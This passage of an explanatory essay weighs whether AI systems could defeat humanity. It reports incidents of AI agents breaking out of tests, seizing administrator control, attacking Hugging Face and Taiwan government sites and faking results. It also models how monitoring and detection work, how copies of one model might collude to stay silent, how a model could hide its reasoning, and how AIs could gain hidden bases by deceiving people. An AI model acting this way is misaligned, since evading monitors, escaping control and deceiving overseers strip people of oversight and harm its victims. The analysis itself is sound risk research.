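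Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has confirmed the attack. The ministry attributes it to hackers overseas. It says that its own monitoring detected the attack, that it began sending warnings on 20 July and that the affected agencies have since dealt with the problem. Experts suspect that the hackers were Chinese, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this.

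Accounts differ on how much the agents did by themselves. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes this is the first publicly known case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry calls it a hybrid of manual work and agents. The Straits Times quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep as saying that "there's still a human in there somewhere", since somebody had to choose the target. These descriptions may not conflict, because people could have picked the victim and prepared the tools before leaving most of the intrusion to the agents. What the agents did matters more to the question of whether AI could defeat human security than who chose the target, since the argument already assumes AIs with hostile goals.

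Much less is known about how criminals use AI. Saxe told ChinaTalk that cybercrime does between $500 billion and $1 trillion of damage a year, and he guesses the total has grown by about 10% a year. He also cites FBI figures that show only a little extra damage from AI. But 10% growth on $500 billion is $50 billion a year, so several billion dollars of damage due to AI would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary increase. Saxe says nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, are using AI. He wants to set up an organisation to estimate their use of it.

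### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

Saxe thinks well-known security practices, such as isolating the agents properly and having people watch them, would have stopped the incidents at the AI companies. Much of the evidence supports him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote out their plans plainly in reasoning that OpenAI could have monitored. Anthropic says checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the runs live would have helped expose its problem sooner.

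Quick repairs may not be enough to contain AI agents. After the incident on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had misused, withdrew the credentials they had taken and tightened access. The agents were back on the internet and had a new message board on the day the rebuilt service went into use. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but left the agents connected to a service that could reach the internet.

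Saxe limits his claim to the abilities of models in mid-2026 or slightly earlier, and expects containment to get harder. Companies train models by running thousands of copies on long tasks, and the copies need more access when the tasks are more realistic.

His point also addresses the wrong side of the attack for this question, because isolation and monitoring are up to the agent's operator. A government that sends agents to spy on a rival will not hold them back, and neither would an AI that had escaped its owner's control. Security then depends on how well the victims defend themselves, and their record is mixed. Hugging Face removed the agents within days, and an open-source maintainer saw through the fake identities, but the companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice the intrusions.

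None of the known victims had the strongest defences, such as those of a large bank or a military command. Anthropic's models got in by basic means. OpenAI, also a victim, has every reason to protect its research, but Saxe compares security around training and testing at the leading AI companies to that of a graduate students' computer lab. Taiwan's defenders at least have plenty of practice. The island's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, though a great many of these must have been trivial.

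The laboratory incidents seem unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police and the public before anyone had linked it to OpenAI, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it might be the last one people get.

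### The attacks nobody hears about

Known attacks are a biased sample, because an attack usually becomes known only if somebody notices it. Suppose agents carry out 100 clumsy attacks and 100 careful ones, and victims notice 80 of the clumsy attacks and 10 of the careful ones. Clumsy attacks would then make up 89% of the known cases but only half of all cases. Anyone who judged AI attackers by the known cases would greatly overestimate how easy they are to catch.

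The three breaches at Anthropic came to light because the company that ran the agents searched its own records and published what it found, which a criminal gang would not do. Anthropic could see the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its model through its own service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company could have noticed. Dream could describe the attack on Taiwan in such detail because it had recovered the agents' entire workspace, which a more careful attacker might not have left accessible.

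The public record is also biased in the other direction, because organisations have little reason to announce that an agent tried to break in and failed. It therefore contains far more successes than failures. It shows that agents can break into real systems, but not how often their attempts succeed. Anthropic's and AISI's figures do include runs in which nothing happened, but neither organisation had told its agents to attack outsiders.

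The number of careful attacks that have gone unnoticed depends on how well agents can hide. Saxe thinks that current models can carry out an attack from start to finish but not very stealthily, and that this might change within a year. If he is right, agents working alone may have carried out few hidden attacks so far. Skilled people who use agents for part of the work could already be much harder to find.

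## What happens when failed attempts are noticed

The formula for repeated attempts treats failure as free. In practice, a failed break-in can leave traces, and defenders who notice them may be able to stop the whole campaign. Let *d* be the chance that a failure leads them to do so. An attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, or fails and brings the campaign to an end with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. Failures without consequences only delay the outcome, so what matters is how likely success is compared with capture. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the defenders stop it is

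*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 0.001, this gives:

| Chance *d* that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of success before capture | Average number of attempts before the campaign ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, given enough attempts | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 909 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10 |

When failures had no consequences, 3,000 attempts were enough for a 95% chance of success. If *d* is 0.01, no number of attempts raises the chance above about 9%, because the campaign will almost certainly have succeeded or been detected within the first thousand attempts.

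When *p* and *d* are both small, the result is close to *p*/(*p* + *d*), so only their ratio matters. An AI gains as much from becoming ten times better at avoiding capture as from becoming ten times better at breaking in.

Detection makes an even larger difference to attacks with several stages. An attacker that kept its progress and could make 10,000 tries at each of ten stages, with no consequences for failure, was almost certain to get through them all. If each failed try instead has probability *d* of ending the campaign, the attacker's chance of completing all ten stages is 39% when *d* is 0.0001 and about four in 100 billion when *d* is 0.01.

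Defenders seldom know their own *d*, and using an average value can mislead them. Suppose *d* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001 and stays the same for the whole campaign. The attacker's chance of success is then 50%, the average of 9% and 91%. Putting the average *d* of about 0.005 into the formula would give only 17%.

The formula also leaves out what happens after the first success, when defenders can sometimes notice the attack and undo it. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents about two days after they broke in, which would have defeated an attack that needed months of control over a system.

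### From an alert to a response

An alarm doesn't end a campaign unless somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff noticed agents misbehaving several times from May onward, but started shutting them down only after an alert on 19 July. OpenAI reports that on 27 June a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and learned that agents were exchanging messages through the service that supplied their software, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of that service, yet hacking tests resumed two days later.

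The alerts involved different test and training runs, so they weren't all failures in a single campaign. Still, they show that *d* can be much lower than the chance that an alarm goes off. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

One reason alerts go uninvestigated is a shortage of people. Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that security teams have spent 25 years building detectors for suspicious activity, but a person still has to check whether each alert is a real breach. Even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people doing this. Tens of thousands of AI agents could investigate far more alerts, and Saxe considers this one of the main ways AI could favour defenders.

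Defenders can also read what agents write while they reason. OpenAI wasn't doing this when its agents escaped and now plans to. But ChinaTalk warns in its notes on the interview that companies might accidentally train models to hide their true reasoning. If a company penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. There would then be fewer alerts even though the model was no safer.

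The protection from detection also depends on whether a capture stops every copy or only one. Suppose *d* is 0.01, but each capture stops a single copy and tells the defenders nothing about the rest. Each copy still has only a 9% chance of success, but if 32 copies work separately, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Together they would make about 2,900 attempts on average, close to the 3,000 needed when failures have no consequences. Catching copies one at a time therefore gives very little protection if the attacker can easily start more.

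A company that runs a model only on its own computers can in principle stop all the copies at once. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because its copies run on machines that belong to many people. Stopped copies can also leave discoveries behind for others, as they did on OpenAI's message board. But identical copies tend to leave similar traces, so catching one may show defenders how to find the rest.

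### Tracing an attack to its source

To stop every copy, defenders have to know where the attack comes from. Hugging Face couldn't tell in July, and according to The Record, OpenAI publicly named its own models only five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Some of the agents' methods made them harder to trace, such as using other people's login details. One agent had a public screenshot service load a page that requested data from Hugging Face, then read the answer from the screenshot. Hugging Face's records of that request would presumably have pointed to the screenshot service.

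Slow tracing would be more dangerous in an international crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's computers. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state might retaliate against it while the agents continued to spread. In a real attack, finding the cause might take much longer than a week.

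### Turning off the machines

The obvious way to stop a hostile AI is to turn off the computers it runs on. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky accepts that if it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers were. The AIs would therefore need somewhere safe to run before anyone realised what they were doing.

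He suggests several ways AIs could get such a base. They could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers and buy property for them. They could exploit flaws in a company's computers to appear to do their assigned work while using the machines for something else. They might also make a deal with a government. Once established, the base could be dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries, and the scale of the threat might remain unclear.

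Somebody could notice each of these steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in ten agrees to help an AI, and that each person who refuses has a 10% chance of exposing it. The AI would then have a 53% chance of recruiting one ally before exposure, but only about a 0.2% chance of recruiting ten. An AI that posed as an ordinary employer would do much better, because the people who turned it down would have nothing to report. Karnofsky's argument is therefore stronger for AIs that can get help from people who don't know who they are working for.

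Shutdown also becomes more disruptive as people rely more on AI. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and turning them all off would then stop much useful work. Officials would have to decide whether to do so on incomplete evidence, knowing that a false alarm could be ruinous. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue even though stopping it would have caused very little disruption by comparison.

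### Options of last resort

If an AI had already spread around the world, turning off particular data centres might not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three things the United States might then do alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI poses an imminent threat to the government or to human well-being on a vast scale, and that it can keep itself running without human maintainers.

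The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulses would induce high voltages in wires and could destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may also be well shielded. One explosion produces a field above 75% of full strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length while the atmosphere recovered. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. The pulses could also wreck power grids, which people might need more than the AI does.

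The second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI can't copy itself or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- **Disabling the domain name system.** This system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so the government might be able to act quickly. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, so it could take a day for most lookups to fail, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
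- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller ones.
- **Cutting physical connections.** Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and important groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. However, there are more than a thousand other exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables.

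Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise this without the internet. They would also lose services that depend on the internet, including parts of the financial system, traffic control, and power and water control.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while a "hunter/killer" AI would look for it and delete it. The hunter's operators could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to scavenge for machines. But the hunter might also need as much independence as its target to win, which would make it hard to control. Vermeer calls these AI tools highly speculative, but thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options.

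Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries in advance. This pessimistic finding covers a narrow case, and he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, and anything that required long negotiations. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* cites a different RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure, even from a superintelligence. Defenders who act before an AI has spread have many more options than the three Vermeer studied.

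### Early failures as warnings

If some AIs try to take over and fail before any AI is able to succeed, people will have a warning. They could then improve monitoring, restrict the most dangerous systems and look for other AIs with similar plans, which would make later attempts less likely to work.

Suppose four campaigns take place one after another, with *p* and *d* both at 0.001. Each has a 50% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If the defenders instead make *d* ten times higher after each failed campaign, the total chance is only 55%, nearly all of it from the first campaign. People who learn quickly are therefore much safer, provided they survive the first serious attempt. This assumes that the AIs don't improve in the meantime. If *p* also rose tenfold after each failure, the defenders' work would only keep them from falling behind.

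Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could use them to stop a takeover. He compares the AIs to rebels, who mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks on their government and wait until they see a chance to act together and win. A country can then go suddenly from peace to civil war. Meanwhile, a few AIs might cause trouble without persuading the world to give up AI, while the rest would behave well and become more numerous and useful.

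Waiting is risky for an AI because its owners may replace it with a newer model that has different goals. An AI that expects this might prefer a poor chance now to no chance later. Waiting also works only if every AI that plans to rebel keeps quiet. Karnofsky's reply is therefore strongest if successive models share goals, since an old model would then lose little by leaving the attempt to its successors. If their goals differ, it seems quite likely that some will make premature attempts and fail.

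### Whether people would act on a warning

People may notice a warning and still do very little. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist but have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
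- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the AIs that do have such goals.

Their standard of survival is fairly low. They would say humanity had survived even if AIs governed the world, as long as people could still make meaningful choices about their own lives. So some of their stories would count as disempowerment.

Warnings matter most for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to one if it is large, if an AI clearly caused it, and if nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. Small accidents are likely but seldom change policy, while those large enough to change it are less likely and may do terrible damage. Cappelen and colleagues add that a near miss might be enough to prompt a ban.

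The attack on Hugging Face meets only some of these conditions. AI agents clearly carried it out, but it did limited damage, and because basic precautions might have prevented it, people can treat it as a case of poor security at one company. OpenAI's response consists largely of better isolation, monitoring, training and incident handling. These measures would make a repeat less likely but would not stop anyone from building more powerful models. The attack was not the only warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

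Societies have responded strongly to some harms from technology and weakly to others. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and the accident at Three Mile Island made it much harder to build nuclear reactors, although it injured nobody. But cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and no country has given up cars or eliminated every source of air pollution. People seem readier to abandon a technology when they don't yet depend on it. Cappelen and colleagues similarly warn of "points of no return", after which AI is so embedded in the economy and private life that people find it very hard to resist further development.

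Competition makes a ban even harder. A company or country that stops developing AI gives up the benefits but remains exposed to the risks that its rivals create. Saxe told ChinaTalk that a pause sounded great if all the Chinese and American laboratories joined it, but he didn't expect that to happen. Governments can still act on a warning before a disaster happens, though a strong reaction can also weaken defence. Saxe says the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of their hacking abilities. He thinks this was a mistake because defenders were using such models to fix thousands of bugs.

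### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Another reason for hope is that an AI that attacked people would face many others of similar ability, including some assigned to catch it. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power fails if the AIs side with each other, and his point applies to monitoring too. He imagines attackers cooperating with the AIs that people rely on for cybersecurity. In the detection formula, *d* would then fall close to zero, because the monitors would see the failed attempts and not report them.

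Such a conspiracy would be hard to keep secret if each AI decided independently whether to reveal it. If each of 700 agents had only a 1% chance of alerting people, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.9%. Yet apparently none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted people, which suggests that copies of one model don't decide independently. If people use copies of a model to monitor other copies, the monitors may all stay silent.

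Using models from several companies should help, though rival companies often train their models in similar ways. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers that promote their employer's success, often at the expense of other companies. They see this as a reason to expect conflict between AIs and people, but it is also a reason to expect conflict among AIs, since an AI that works for a bank has little reason to help another AI rob it.

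But conflict among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people. Rival empires have often fought over a territory without sparing the people who lived there. The balance-of-power objection holds only if at least some powerful AIs would defend people and have enough computing power to win. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity. Without that assumption, the objection is serious, and its strength depends mainly on how similar the AIs' goals are.

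### How long oversight would have to last

Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity would survive for thousands of years, which would require extremely reliable oversight because small yearly risks accumulate, just as they do over repeated attempts. If oversight had a 1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 9,500.

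The long-run risk is lower if oversight keeps improving. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total over all future years would be only about 2%. AI could help by speeding up safety research. But Cappelen and colleagues expect danger and safety to increase at uneven rates, so the danger may grow faster at times. They also think successful oversight would encourage researchers to build more powerful systems, because there would seem to be little reason to stop.

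## Smarter than humans, or more numerous

The largest group of AI agents known to have attacked anyone had about 700 members, and Hugging Face's staff removed it within days. To defeat humanity, AIs would have to be much more intelligent than people, or there would have to be vastly more of them.

### Cognitive superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument from intelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers". As Karnofsky recounts in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, such an AI could:

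- do research that leads to still better AI
- break into software all over the world
- manipulate people
- quickly make a great deal of money
- plan better than any human, and avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop
- develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but powerful enough to beat human armies.

These abilities reinforce one another. An AI that excelled at AI research could use that skill to gain the other abilities, and money would buy it more computers. In the earlier formulas, such an AI would have a high chance *p* of succeeding at each attempt and a low chance *d* of being stopped after a failure.

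Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus sets out their reasons. A superintelligence could find strategies that depend on science people don't yet have. It could remember far more than a person, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality. It might also think thousands of times faster than people, because the switches in computer chips are much faster than neurons. At a thousand times human speed, it would do about 19 years of thinking in a week.

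In *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, but still thinks an AI could be dangerous. He imagines a version of Google whose staff share thoughts directly, remember whatever they like and think 100 times faster than ordinary people. He believes this company could threaten humanity's survival if it had enough time.

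### The chess comparison

Anyone who plays a modern chess program can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves the program will make. (Someone who could predict all its moves could play just as well.) Yudkowsky calls this kind of ignorance "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If people would be in the same position against a superintelligence, their inability to imagine how it would win is no reason to think it would lose.

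Skill matters so much in chess partly because a game involves many decisions, so small advantages add up. If the better player won each exchange 55% of the time, and the first player to get 20 exchanges ahead won the contest, the better player would win 98% of contests. If a single exchange decided the contest, the better player would win only 55%.

Other games leave little room for skill. A careful child can draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, calls the possible improvement above human performance "headroom". She guesses that the tasks that matter for power have a lot of it, but says this is an open question. Some tasks have little headroom because they involve chaotic systems. For example, an AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, however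 clever it was.

Ricón has similar doubts about predicting societies. He is very sceptical of a story in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy, because no one could model the world accurately enough to plan that. But he expects unpleasant surprises in software, where the same input reliably gives the same result. In 2021, for example, researchers found that the makers of the Pegasus spyware had broken into phones by building a small virtual computer out of the operations of an old image format. The chess comparison seems strongest for breaking into computers, since an AI can practise on its own copy of a program millions of times, which it can't do with a war or a revolution.

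Ricón also argues that people know the laws of physics well enough to foresee roughly what an AI would do, even if its exact plans would surprise them. This is only partly reassuring. Physicists had worked out the quantum theory behind the transistor by the early 1930s, but nobody built a working one until 1947.

Chess also differs in that the players start with equal forces, whereas people start with nearly all the weapons, money, land and legal authority. If the better player in the invented contest begins 18 exchanges behind, its chance of winning falls from 98% to 33%. But if it wins 70% of the exchanges instead of 55%, its chance of winning from the same position is 82%. So a large enough advantage in skill can make up for a very bad start, provided that the contest is long and leaves enough room for skill to affect the result.

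Grace knows of no good reason to expect intelligence to overcome every other advantage. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. These comparisons show that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but they are limited evidence about superintelligence, because elephants don't plan campaigns against gnats and the gap between two people may be tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

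### Knowledge that takes experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as curing cancer. He argues that thinking about existing papers would never be enough to understand how the body works, because researchers also need experiments, many of which give contradictory results. Nintil quotes this argument and accepts most of it.

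The effect of slow experiments is easy to calculate. If a share *s* of a project's time goes on work that faster thinking can't shorten, and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times faster. If half the time goes on experiments and construction, thinking 50 times faster doesn't quite double the speed of the project. If only a tenth does, the project goes about 8.5 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could only make it ten times faster.

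Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments. According to Kraus, they expect it to use simulations, learn much more from existing data, design technology with wide safety margins and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. All of these reduce *s* in the formula. Kraus accepts that the gains could be very large, but doubts they would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

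Large projects also need materials and workers. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Ricón suggests that an AI could get money online, rent laboratories and hire staff under a false identity. But this would be slower and easier to notice than thinking alone.

These limits matter much less for breaking into computers. Testing an exploit may take only seconds, and the attacker needs little beyond computing power.

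Grace has a more basic objection to treating intelligence as the source of human power. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is far more powerful because billions of people have accumulated knowledge and work together. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person to out-invent a whole society. Grace thinks AIs would probably be good at learning what people already know and at coordinating, so they could still become powerful. But her objection suggests that the number of AIs matters as well as how clever each one is.

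### Several hundred million copies

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky says one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. His reason is that developing a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has trained a human-level AI can use the same computers to run a huge number of copies.

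Let *C* be the number of calculations needed for training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer). Let *r* be the number that one copy needs per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the training computation could run

*C* / (*r* × 3.15 × 10⁷)

copies for a year. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky takes *C* to be 10³⁰ and *r* to be 10¹⁴, which gives about 317 million copies. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

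He bases these inputs on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needed for AI that would transform the economy. They are very uncertain, and changing either of them tenfold changes the result tenfold:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Running cost per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 billion |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
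| 10³⁰ | 10¹³ | 3.2 billion |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10³¹ | 10¹⁵ | 317 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |

Karnofsky assumes that running a human-level AI takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. He chose inputs that fit an early arrival of human-level AI, around 2036, and says her central estimates would give even more copies of the AI, but later.

The number is much smaller for a real model. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token. At ten tokens a second, the computation used for training would run only about 150,000 copies for a year. Developers usually increase both the size of their models and the amount of training data, so training and running the models both take more computation. If Meta scaled Llama up in this way to 10³⁰ FLOP of training,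 the same calculation would give about 24 million copies.

Still, 24 million copies could work as many hours as about 105 million full-time employees, because each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while an employee works about 2,000. But if a model needs long reasoning or many tries to match a good human expert, each copy uses more computing power, so fewer can run at once.

### Memory, money and chips

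Ricón objects that Karnofsky counts calculations and ignores memory. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, takes up about 350 gigabytes. Ricón assumes that OpenAI trained it on 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes each, which together could hold only about 90 copies. If calculations were the only limit, the same chips could run about 86,000 copies at one token a second (Ricón gives 125,000).

Memory limits the number of copies, but not necessarily to a few dozen, because many copies can share one set of the numbers that make up a model. Each copy needs separate memory only for its own work in progress. If each of the 90 sets served 100 copies, the chips could run 9,000. At a more useful ten tokens a second, the count based on calculations falls to a similar figure, about 8,600.

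A recent estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page that collects the research group's reports, is that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open ones. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ calculations a second per copy gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Together they could run at most 200 million copies.

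These figures cover all the world's chips, which no single company controls. OpenAI used a little over a tenth of the total at the end of 2025. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compared the tokens that OpenAI's models could process with the tokens a person processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. It concluded that OpenAI could deploy millions of digital workers, perhaps tens of millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks.

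The blogger Milkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 20 million H100s would supply the labour of 40 million people, about 4% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. So tens of millions of agents could probably run today, but they are not yet equivalent to that many people. The largest deployment described earlier, OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026, involved tens of thousands of agents.

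Running so many copies would be expensive at today's prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest range cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the United States. But Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If this continued for two years, the annual cost would drop to about $170 billion. The supply of chips might then limit the number of copies more than money would.

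A company would also need its computers for other work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company would not turn its training computers over to running AI researchers, because it would then have none left to train the next model. The magazine guesses that a laboratory would spend about 60% of its computing on customers, 30% on training and 10% on experiments. With this split, a company would have far fewer copies for its own research, though the copies serving customers would still be running.

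### How copies differ from a population

A human engineer takes more than 20 years to raise and educate, while a new copy of a model starts work within minutes with everything the model learned in training. Copies can also be much faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by a group of forecasters, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people, and their thinking would be of higher quality.

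Small groups of copies can already do some research well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings on a forum. They closed 97% of the gap between a starting score and a target in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours, so this doesn't show that each was a better researcher. They could also use a numerical score to check whether an idea had worked. AIs planning to defeat humanity would mostly lack such a score.

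Larger groups are harder to organise. Nine agents form 36 pairs, but the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board formed about 720,000 pairs, so they couldn't all keep track of one another. A population of 100 million would need something like departments and managers. But copies would avoid some problems that slow down companies, such as staff who leave and take their knowledge with them.

Somebody also has to check the work. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Hostile AIs would have no reason to wait for human approval, but a copy checking another copy's work might make the same mistake. Shared blind spots would affect strategy as well as hacking, because a false belief about how an army would respond could ruin every copy's plan at once. Defenders with access to the same model could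 look for such weaknesses in advance.

Numbers cannot always make up for a lack of skill. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. A large population is most useful for work that divides into many separate pieces, such as searching software for flaws, and less useful when success depends on one very good plan.

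Grace notes that large companies combine the intelligence of thousands of people and seek power for goals that differ slightly from everybody else's, yet societies mostly keep them under control. But a company's workers are people, who can resign, refuse an order or call the police. Hundreds of millions of AIs that coordinated against humanity would be harder to control than a company of the same size, because the workers themselves would be hostile.

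### Human-level AI before superintelligence

Human-level AIs may work under human direction for some time before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky says he expects months or years to pass between AIs of nearly human ability and very powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods tested on weak AIs might fail on the first AI able to kill everyone. Kraus replies that they don't make clear why there should be such a sharp divide between the two. If abilities rise gradually, people could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

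The argument from intelligence would change greatly if several years passed before a superintelligence appeared, because people would have better tools by then than in 2026. Grace argues that a superintelligence should be compared with people who have the best AI tools of the time, which might leave a much smaller gap. Carlsmith expects that earlier AIs would also have helped those people strengthen their defences. Karnofsky thinks that human-level AIs might do the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months.

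In the argument from numbers, these same AIs are the danger. A superintelligence would have to overcome millions of capable defenders if they reliably work for people, but if they don't, humanity might lose control before a superintelligence exists. People would also have little time to adjust if costs kept falling as fast as they have recently. If the cost of human-level work fell 13-fold a year and spending stayed the same, AIs could go from doing 1% as much thinking as humanity to doing an equal amount in less than two years. Grace imagines a slower change, with AI taking several decades to grow from a minuscule share of the world's thinking to most of it.

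Limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger either. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* quotes Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, comparing a world with few AIs and plenty of computers to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could rent or steal computing power, copy itself, earn money and rent more, and few other AIs would be on guard against it. A government that wanted to keep the number of AIs small would therefore need to know who was using large groups of chips, and for what.

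## From control of computers to power over people

To defeat humanity in Karnofsky's sense, hundreds of millions of AIs that could break into almost any computer would still have to turn that ability into control over the people who run the power stations, grow the food and carry the weapons. Governments have hoped for about twenty years to do serious physical damage by hacking, but the results have mostly disappointed them.

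### What hackers have done to physical systems

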